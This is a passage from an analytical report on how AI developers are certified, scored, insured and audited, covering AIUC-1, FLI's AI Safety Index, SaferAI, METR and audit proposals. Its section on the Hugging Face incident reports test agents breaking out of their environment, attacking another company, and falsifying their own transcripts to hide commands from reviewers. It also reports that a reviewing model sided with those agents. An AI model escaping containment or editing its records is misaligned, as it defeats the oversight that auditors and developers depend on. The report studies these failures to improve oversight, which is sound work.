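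Policy limits and exclusions also weaken an insurer's incentive to prevent the worst harms. If a policy pays at most $10 million and an agent causes $2 billion of harm, the insurer covers 0.5% of it, so preventing that harm is worth no more to the insurer than preventing a $10 million loss.

Kvist accepts that the insurance market may not be able to cover the largest risks. He points to American nuclear power, where operators must buy insurance and, by his account, the government covers damage above about $15 billion. He thinks insurers could start by covering AI losses in the millions and work up to tens of billions as they gain confidence. In the meantime, someone other than the insurer would have to check for catastrophic risks.

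The Society domain is supposed to cover some of those risks. Kvist says it was the most contested part of the standard, because purchasers worry more about their own data than about whether a product could help with a large cyberattack. To its credit, AIUC included it anyway. But Zeltser warns that developers can satisfy some of the requirements in the Safety and Society domains with documents alone. If so, the Society domain is among the parts of the certificate most open to checklist compliance, and it is also where insurers have the least to lose.

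### What insurers did about computers

Kvist likes to cite older kinds of insurance. Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company inspected houses in Philadelphia in the 1750s, and insurers later funded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical products. In both cases, the insurers that paid for fire losses also paid for the inspections. AIUC instead collects fees from the companies it inspects, and others pay the claims.

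Cyber insurance is a closer and less flattering comparison. When companies began to suffer losses from hacking, their existing policies often didn't mention it, and Dattani says insurers and customers spent years suing each other over who should pay. When insurers began selling separate cyber policies, they still often relied on what customers wrote in their applications. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. According to Travelers, the company had said it used multi-factor authentication, an extra login check, but used it only on its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

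One lawsuit can't establish how common this was, but it shows why an insurer may not check applicants' statements. If the insurer can cancel a policy because of a false statement, it can collect premiums from everyone and investigate only the customers who make a claim. AIUC's tests come before the policy, so they could correct this weakness. But an insurer could still dispute a claim by arguing that the developer had changed the agent since its last test.

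Some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related risks altogether, for reasons Dattani and his colleague David Meyer discuss in an interview with Security & GRC Decoded. These exclusions benefit AIUC because they leave a gap that its own policies can fill. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* compares the situation to shipping. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance, so Iran's oil exports plummeted when ships carrying its oil could not get insured.

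An AI developer that can't get insurance can usually go on selling without it, unless its customers require it. Insurers' refusal to provide cover would therefore restrain AI developers much less than it restrained Iran's oil trade. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making liability insurance compulsory, so that developers could no longer sell without it.

### The accountants join in

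On 19 October 2026 the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, announced a partnership with AIUC. Their new assurance combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organizations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

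The combination makes sense for buyers because SOC 2 covers how a company protects data and AIUC-1 covers what its agent does. But the partnership does not by itself resolve Zeltser's criticism, since two organisations can sell a joint product while each keeps control of its own standard. It would do so only if it gave the AICPA or another outside body power over AIUC-1's requirements, the accreditation of its auditors or the technical tests.

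The AICPA could also have its peer reviewers compare a firm's AIUC-1 audits with each other, as they now do with SOC 2 reports. Careless auditors would then be more likely to be caught, although nobody would repeat the test attacks on the agent.

### Whether certified agents fail less often

Insurance claims would be the best evidence that AIUC-1 works, but the results AIUC's founders have described come from tests. Kvist says that some kinds of attack succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round, and that the rate often falls by 90% after the developer makes repairs. A reduction that large, which would take a 25% success rate down to 2.5%, would make certification useful even if AIUC eventually passed every developer that applied.

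It may also overstate the improvement. Labenz cited a paper, "The Attacker Moves Second", which found that developers can defend against a fixed list of attacks, but human attackers who adapt to the defences almost always get through. Kvist replied that AIUC keeps adding new attacks to its quarterly tests, and that when to stop is a matter of judgment and cost.

KPMG's aIQ Capture went through more than 900 tests, which found no critical or major vulnerabilities, according to Aisha Tahirkheli, a principal at the firm. She also told CFO Dive that certification doesn't eliminate risk. The test result is encouraging, but it was reported by the company that holds the certificate, and the product's users are KPMG's own staff, who have less reason to attack it than strangers would.

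Claims data will take time to accumulate. If 5% of uncertified agents and 2% of certified ones led to a claim each year, researchers would need about 590 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to compare agents that do similar work, because a careful developer may be more likely to seek certification.

Quarterly tests could provide evidence sooner. AIUC could publish how many certified agents fail each round, how many lose their certificates and how many applicants never pass. It could also have a random sample of certified agents retested with attacks that neither AIUC nor the developers have seen.

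## Public safety scorecards that take no fee from developers

AIUC earns its income from the developers whose agents it certifies. Two non-profits grade AI developers without being asked and charge them nothing: the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and SaferAI, which is based in France and specialises in AI risk management. Neither risks losing a client over a bad grade, and a developer can't escape one by hiring another rater. But without a contract they have no right to see private information, so they rely mostly on what developers choose to publish.

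### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use | B− |
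| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published plans for identifying and reducing severe risks | B− |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection for whistleblowers | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about models and incidents, positions on safety laws | B+ |

FLI's staff collected model cards, research papers, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each developer a 35-question survey about things companies rarely publish, such as their financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. xAI did not reply, though it had answered the previous survey.

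Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each developer a letter grade in the domains that matched their field. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI converted the grades to numbers, with an A as 4, a B as 3 and an F as 0, then averaged them within each domain and averaged the six domain scores.

Because the six domains count equally, a developer with an F for existential safety and a B for everything else would score 2.5, a C+, which would match the best grade in the Index.

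### Who rose and who fell

| Developer | Score | Grade | Previous edition (winter 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

OpenAI's lower grade is weak evidence that its conduct got worse. FLI rounds scores down to a letter grade, and OpenAI's score was 0.02 points below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If five experts graded each domain, OpenAI would have reached a C+ had two of them each raised one of its domain grades by a single step, such as from C to C+. FLI's text even calls the result a C+ in one place. The panel also had a new member, and FLI had added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use.

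xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is harder to dismiss. Reviewers pointed to reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of children and undressed people in photographs. They also found no data on whether its models could speed up AI research, and no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

Some of the reviewers' findings are more useful than the letter grades. None of the nine developers had put the flagship model under review through a human uplift trial, which compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

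### Scoring what developers promise

SaferAI grades only safety frameworks, the documents that set out how developers will manage catastrophic risks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported an early round of these ratings, which used 65 criteria. SaferAI later published a full study of twelve developers' frameworks, which required 780 scores.

For each criterion, SaferAI checks whether the framework contains a particular commitment, such as a stated limit on acceptable risk or a yearly outside audit. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 25% or 50% for a partial treatment, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm wording ("we will") scores higher than discretionary wording ("we may consider"). SaferAI weights the criteria by importance within four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the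 process. One or two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

SaferAI also calculated what a developer would score if it copied the best passage on each criterion from the twelve frameworks. Suppose one framework scores 90% on audits and 10% on risk limits, and another scores 10% and 50%. With equal weights they average 50% and 30%, but a developer that copied the audit section from the first and the risk limits from the second would score 70%. Across all 65 criteria, a developer that copied this way would score 54%, three times the median.

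The 54% shows that developers could promise much more without inventing anything. It also shows that scoring documents can reward checklist compliance, because a competent lawyer could write most of the improved framework without anyone changing a model. SaferAI acknowledges that it scores whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good or whether the developer keeps it. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. A developer could also earn marks for setting a danger threshold too high to ever stop a release.

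A scorecard will also underrate a careful developer that writes little down. SaferAI's defence is that developers should publish their commitments so that others can hold them to account. That argument is stronger if developers face penalties for breaking those commitments. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, although that is a small sum for the richest ones.

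SaferAI takes no fees from the developers it scores, but it helped one of them, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI disclosed its role, and readers can check its published reasons for each score to judge whether it was generous to G42. This is still a milder version of the problem with AIUC, which advises developers and then tests the result.

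### Where the two rankings agree

Five developers appear in both scorecards:

| Developer | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, frameworks only | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 16% |

The rankings differ only on Google DeepMind and Meta, whose SaferAI scores are one percentage point apart. The overall scores correlate at about 0.87, well above the average of 0.54 between ESG raters, but five companies are too few for a precise estimate.

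The two scorecards are not independent, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would otherwise be. FLI uses SaferAI's indicators for its frameworks domain and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied. Both organizations also read many of the same public documents, as ESG raters do.

SaferAI attributes Meta's slight lead to the criteria it uses: Meta's framework describes specific ways its models could cause a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". FLI also credits safety research and outside testing, where Google DeepMind is much stronger. But Google DeepMind beats Meta even in FLI's frameworks domain. FLI's experts may have weighed the commitments differently, or the difference may come from timing, since both companies updated their frameworks before the experts graded them.

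SaferAI and FLI also assessed different versions of Anthropic's policy. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version, before Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. FLI's experts saw the newer version and still ranked Anthropic first, though one of them wrote that the company's retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry.

The scorecards agree much less on how good the leaders are in absolute terms. A score of 34% would be a failing mark at many schools, while a C+ is respectable. SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and calls them aspirational. Neither rater has shown how often developers with a given score later cause harm, so a purchaser can use the grades to compare developers but not to estimate the probability of an accident.

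### Donors, campaigns and headlines

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has unusually little reason to fear losing its next grant, as a donor-funded rater may. According to its *Finances*, FLI spent about $17 million in 2024 and raised only $85,000 from individual and new donors. An endowment from the programmer Vitalik Buterin covered the difference. FLI refuses donations from large technology companies and from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. xAI has just received an F, although its founder, Elon Musk, paid for FLI's first research grants about a decade ago.

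FLI says that its donors do not influence its positions, except for Jaan Tallinn, who is both a donor and a director. The forum comment *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried* names him as an early investor in Anthropic. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a conference biography, describes him as a former investor director of DeepMind and a board member of the Center for AI Safety, which has publicly attacked Anthropic. These ties could bias him in different directions, and there is no evidence that he has affected any grade. Outside experts set the grades, but FLI selects the experts and indicators and compiles the evidence. It could reassure readers by listing its directors' holdings in AI companies next to the results.

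FLI's policy aims may matter more than its money. One indicator records whether a developer endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. A developer could think such a ban unwise and still test its models carefully. The indicator is one of ten in its domain. If experts weighted all ten equally, moving from the worst mark to an A on it would raise the overall score by only about 0.07 points, but that is more than three times the gap between OpenAI's score and a C+.

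Campaigners also benefit from press coverage, and bad grades attract it, which gives the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a reason to grade harshly. FLI lists the New York Times, the Financial Times and Nature among the outlets that covered the previous edition. If FLI marked every developer down by half a grade, the ranking would stay the same and a purchaser could still use it to choose between two developers, but a legislator asking whether the whole industry is failing would be misled.

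### Grading companies on what they disclose

FLI acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor safety from poor disclosure. It has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and it cannot judge some important practices, such as how much a developer spends to protect its models from theft.

The five developers that answered the survey took the top five places, averaging 1.83 compared with 0.58 for the other four. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or the answers may have given the experts more to credit. Participation in the survey is also one of the indicators, so answering counts directly toward the score. The Foundation Model Transparency Index had the same difficulty, as companies that wrote their own reports scored higher.

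Mistral objects to the Index for another reason. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026) that the approach penalises open models, which customers can download, modify and surround with their own safety controls. The complaint is fair for some indicators, because FLI grades companies on preventing users from removing safeguards, which is hard for a developer that gives its model away. But releasing open models doesn't prevent Mistral from publishing a safety framework, which it agreed to do at the Seoul AI summit in 2024.

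To guard against unfair grades, FLI chooses experts without conflicts of interest, asks them to use absolute standards, gives them background on Chinese regulation and invites corrections. It also publishes the evidence the experts saw, but keeps their individual grades confidential. This protects them from pressure but hides how much they disagreed. A C could mean that every expert gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. FLI could publish the range of grades for each domain without naming anyone.

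### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". In *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, from the Center's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) count more than 1,000 signatories. Anthropic raised over $81 billion in the offering.

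Anthropic's first place in the Index doesn't contradict the statement, since the best of nine developers can still be unsafe. Two of FLI's leaders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, signed the statement, as did David Krueger, one of the seven experts who graded the developers for the Index.

The Center for AI Safety makes three charges, which Constantin (2026) sets out in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The Index supports two of them fairly well:

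- **Racing.** The Center says Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while presenting this work to investors as a core advantage. FLI's reviewers likewise described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards it, and gave both a D+ for existential safety.
- **Weakened pledges.** The Center criticises Anthropic for dropping its pause pledge. FLI's reviewers did too, though they found similar retreats at three other developers.
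- **Lobbying.** The Center accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. FLI instead credits Anthropic with generally positive engagement on policy, and describes OpenAI and Google DeepMind as more hostile to regulation.

Outsiders could investigate the disagreement about lobbying by comparing the amendments Anthropic asked for with the bills that passed. The signatories also single out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. Their complaint is partly that its reputation is better than its conduct, a gap the Index doesn't measure.

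Krueger gave his grades months before he signed, and FLI averaged them with those of other experts, so his signature doesn't invalidate them. He may have reached both judgments from the same evidence. But if he grades the next edition, Anthropic could reasonably ask whether his public position would make him less willing to change his mind, even if he has no money at risk.

### Whether developers respond

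FLI gives each developer a list of changes that it says could raise future scores with "relatively modest effort". Meta rose from D to D+ after publishing a more detailed framework and offering rewards to outsiders who found flaws related to catastrophic risks. The Index may have prompted these improvements, but either of two other causes could explain them on its own. FLI notes that several developers updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in America and Europe, and its reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to risk changed after a change in the company's leadership.

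SaferAI's scores offer little sign that developers respond to grades. Between its ratings of July 2025 and the later study, none of the five developers in both scorecards improved:

| Developer | July 2025 | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% |

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their safety frameworks during the few months SaferAI was working on the study, and both made some commitments vaguer. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind stopped naming the internal councils responsible for decisions.

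The scorecards have been more successful at getting information. Five companies answered FLI's questions, and FLI published the replies. Employees can now compare a developer's answers about whistleblowing with what happens to them, though filling in the survey doesn't necessarily mean the developer has changed how it treats whistleblowers.

SaferAI could test its influence on developers because it suggests specific improvements for each criterion. It could send each developer its suggestions on a random half of the 65 criteria and hold back the rest for a year. If developers then improved more on the criteria they had heard about, the suggestions probably caused the difference. Changes in the law should affect both halves equally, so they would not explain it.

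### Whether purchasers use the grades

Journalists and consultants have recommended the Index to companies buying AI, but evidence that purchasers act on it is hard to find. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) relates the grades to supplier governance but warns that they don't certify how safely a model performs in use. Enterprise DNA, a company blog, suggests that business leaders read the report. Better evidence would be a contract that requires a minimum grade, or a purchaser that dropped a developer after an F.

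The overall grade poorly suits most purchases. Meta finished well above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall, but did worse than both on current harms, with a D− against their C−. The current harms grade would be more useful to a hospital buying a chatbot, but it covers military contracts and watermarks as well as the safety of the model's answers.

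## Outside evaluators that AI developers invite or pay

The safety scorecards rely mostly on what developers publish. An evaluator that a developer invites can test an unreleased model, read internal records and question staff. But the developer decides whether to invite anyone, and even without paying for a better grade, it can set terms that affect the findings.

### How an invited evaluation runs

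An evaluation starts with a contract. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually negotiate the terms case by case and that the public rarely sees them. However, OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* gives some details of the company's rules on confidentiality and publication. Once the terms are agreed, the evaluator gets access to the model, or to records of its behaviour, for a set period. The evaluator then sends the developer a draft, the developer asks for corrections and cuts, and one or both of them may publish the results.

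| Stage | How the developer can influence the result |
|---|---|
| Contract | Leave awkward questions out of the scope |
| Access | Supply a different version of the model, or a selected set of records |
| Time | Allow too few days for follow-up tests |
| Confidentiality | Stop the evaluator from describing what it saw |
| Review of the draft | Ask for cuts, softer wording or a different emphasis |
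| Publication | Release the favourable results and hold back the rest |

Most of these powers have legitimate uses. Nobody should publish the exact prompts that make a model help design a virus, for example, and a developer may spot mistakes in a draft.

Some evaluators have adopted rules that limit the developer's influence. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, says it assesses versions as close as possible to the one customers will use, with the same tools and safeguards. It has also published its own reports separately from the developer's. Both practices follow a standard that SecureBio wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum.

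METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they discuss it by codename. This protects the developer's plans, but outsiders who don't know an evaluation took place can't tell that its results are missing. If a developer commissions ten evaluations, three find a serious fault and it publishes only the other seven, a purchaser sees seven clean reports. Evaluators could prevent this by registering each evaluation before it begins, as medical researchers do with trials, and revealing the developer's name when the model comes out.

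### Who pays the evaluator

METR relies on donations from foundations and individuals, with some money from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the most advanced developers, but it does accept free use of those developers' models. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest that it can't remove.

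Apollo Research, which also tests advanced models, takes the opposite view on fees. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should earn a fair market rate, as they do in older industries. Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the result, and takes no grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates. Employees with a financial interest in a developer take no part in evaluating it.

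These rules prevent a developer from buying a particular finding, but they don't protect the evaluator's next contract. If Apollo earned 40% of its income from one developer, it would be paid for the current report whatever the report said, but it could still lose that income the following year.

A large contractor depends less on any one client. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many evaluations look only at performance and neglect how often a model writes insecure code or how much its answers vary. His criticism of what evaluators test is sensible, but a purchaser reading a contractor's report would also need to know who commissioned it, who could edit it and what else the contractor sells to the developer, since a harsh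 report could put those sales at risk.

Developers could also pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that they pay into a common fund, which their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, would help to start. The fund would do much less good if each developer could still pick its evaluator. In Gujarat's experiment, the factories could not pick their auditors.

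### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report and the two non-profits published 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

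METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled ones METR had already proposed for investigations like this, and OpenAI added one, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. The questions did not cover how the misbehaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were any good. A purchaser deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next agent would probably care more about the omitted questions.

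OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in all. By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

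METR eventually estimated that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board had joined the attack. The extra days mattered for this estimate because a sample chosen for signs of intrusion would tend to contain too many attackers. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the broader data, but METR could not have insisted on it.

METR could not search OpenAI's systems directly. It also could not question the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. Donors could have covered that sum, but only OpenAI could raise the limit on how fast the investigators used the models, which it did tenfold, or switch off the security filters that had blocked some of the analysis.

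The investigators needed that computing power because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, for much of the reading. METR warns that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and that it could have misled the investigators without their noticing.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. As a safeguard, the report opens with a statement that, apart from cuts noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. If OpenAI had insisted on making an important cut without disclosing it, METR could have changed that statement.

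OpenAI also gave feedback on the draft, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR stands by its conclusions, but it admits in a footnote that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents affected its drafting and redaction decisions. The admission is to its credit, and it shows that an evaluator can feel pressure from a developer that pays it nothing. The condition that predicts when bond raters inflate their grades can be applied to such an evaluator by replacing the fee with future access.

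### The objections about personal ties

Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September. The OpenAI Foundation also put him on the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. Critics have also raised METR's links to effective altruism, a movement that has directed a great deal of charitable money towards AI risk. Critics therefore accuse METR of being too friendly with AI developers and of worrying too much about AI.

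METR replied that it takes no money from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The funding point is irrelevant to an objection about personal ties. The timing is a stronger defense, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI was already discussing the appointment with Christiano during the investigation. There is no evidence that the marriage affected the report. The conflict would be more serious in a future investigation of OpenAI, because Christiano now shares responsibility for overseeing the company's safety work. METR could deal with that by assigning other staff.

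An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. They have a point, since someone who had never worked near these systems would have struggled to understand the transcripts in six days.

### A finding that no certificate would contain

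The agents had worked out how to falsify parts of their own transcripts, so that a transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. METR found such entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The ones it found were small experiments and easy to spot.

A document score could not have revealed this, because it measures what a developer has written about safety. OpenAI's certificates and SOC 2 report concern how it manages AI and protects data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the incident was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. A certificate for OpenAI's products would therefore not have covered it. The finding is a problem for every kind of rater, because an auditor who samples an AI agent's records normally assumes that the agent hasn't edited them.

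But METR was examining a failure that OpenAI already knew about. Finding a fault before anyone suspects it is much harder. SecureBio, for instance, assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but a test of biological risks can't show how a model will behave among hundreds of other agents. Developers could measure how well evaluators find unsuspected faults by planting one in a model and counting how many evaluators find it in the time allowed.

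### Auditing the whole company

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a more demanding arrangement. A frontier AI audit, as they define it, would check a developer's safety and security claims against non-public evidence and compare its practices with outside standards. It would cover the company as a whole, including models that only its own staff use, such as the prototype in the Hugging Face incident. They describe four assurance levels, which tell a reader how much confidence to place in the result:

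| Level | What the auditor works from | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited access and much of the company's own information | How a particular system performs |
| 2 | More private evidence, with less reliance on the company's statements | How well the company manages risk more broadly |
| 3 | Few untested assumptions about systems and procedures | More certain conclusions about the whole company |
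| 4 | Evidence strong enough to expose serious deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters |

Level 1 audits match the best current practice, and the proposal recommends them as a minimum for advanced AI. The leading developers should reach level 2 soon. Nobody can yet audit at level 3 or 4. Level 4 would be good enough to support an international treaty, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*.

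METR's investigation had some of the access expected at level 2, including private records and staff interviews, but its seven questions were too narrow to support conclusions about the company. It was also far from level 4. OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign that they weren't. METR also picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. The results suggested that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Most transcripts were slightly incomplete, so together they recorded only slightly more than 90% of what agents did on the board. The tracing was a good check, but it could not have revealed anything missing from both the messages and the transcripts.

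To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues propose requiring them to disclose their financial relationships, including shares in a developer and fees for other work. They also propose standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a mandatory cooling-off period for people who move between developers and auditors.

Apollo's rules already go beyond disclosure by requiring anyone with a financial interest to step aside. A contractor such as Booz Allen would have to reveal any other business with the developer, and that business could matter more than the audit fee. A cooling-off period would affect METR's recruit from Anthropic, but the rules on money and job changes would not clearly cover a marriage. These rules would also shrink the already small supply of auditors, and developers can outbid auditors for staff. Brundage suggests combining people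 from accounting firms, security testers, non-profits and universities.

The proposal would let companies correct factual errors in a draft but not unduly influence its conclusions. METR's changes to emphasis and tone fall somewhere between factual correction and undue influence. An auditor could make such changes easier to judge by publishing the developer's comments alongside its own response.

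Brundage now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes this kind of auditing but does not plan to do any itself. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch from donors including the AI Underwriting Company. AVERI also accepts donations from non-executive employees of leading developers, which METR refuses. Brundage believes these donors want stricter audits, and he may well be right. But AVERI wants to shape the rules for auditors, so its funding deserves the same disclosure.

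### The developers' own standards body

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The three companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

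*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight, but that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the White House. The proposed authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors.

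According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the working group was still debating in late September whether the body should test models itself and how it would divide that work with the government's testing centre. The group had not set membership rules and did not expect to evaluate Meta or most developers of open models at first. The body's possible leaders included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and its possible science advisers included Christiano and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, though the group had not approached everyone on its list. If Barnes accepted, she would be advising a body that certifies METR's competitors and perhaps METR itself.

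Neither Stan nor 李 says who would pay for the new body. It would be modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms and is funded largely by their fees. If the new body were funded the same way, AI developers would be paying the organisation that decides who may audit them.

Supporters argue that the companies understand the technology best and that the government won't act soon. A White House official told Curi that the leading companies should agree among themselves on what they want. Common standards would also help purchasers, who can't easily compare evaluations that differ in tests and access.

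Critics doubt that the companies will police themselves. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Some people in the industry also fear that the body's standards will keep out smaller competitors, especially those with open models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology supports outside testing but says it won't change companies' behaviour on its own (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). She wants developers to have to fix the faults that testers find, but the new body would need powers to enforce this that its founders have not yet described.

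The comparison with FINRA also leaves out that FINRA is effective because American law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to join it, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The new body could still copy the Gujarat reforms, but since membership would be voluntary, a developer that disliked its auditor could resign and keep selling its models. A broker that leaves FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public.

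## Laws that license private verifiers

Unlike a voluntary standards body, a government can make audits compulsory. It can also encourage them by giving audited developers an advantage in court. American legislators have tried both. Their schemes rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or approves to check AI developers or systems against safety standards.

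The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". The government chooses an outcome, such as no more than one serious data leak a year for every 1,000 products. It licenses several private regulators, and each developer must pay one of them for oversight. One regulator might test products by attacking them manually, while another monitors them continuously. If both achieve the outcome, developers will prefer the cheaper one, so the regulators have a reason to improve their methods. The government can revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients have too many serious leaks.

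Dean Ball, a policy researcher, proposed a version called private governance, which he likens to bank supervision. Developers that chose to join would be protected from some lawsuits. The non-profit Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation, according to LawAI. Ball has since joined OpenAI, as Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify*.

Supporters argue that officials understand AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules go out of date. California's experience supports the second point, since its legislature took about a year and a half to turn an early draft on private AI certification into law, and officials have until 2028 to write the criteria. But regulatory markets work only if the government can measure the outcome. It can count data leaks, but a careless verifier of catastrophic risk could keep its licence for decades before a disaster exposed it.

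### Three schemes compared

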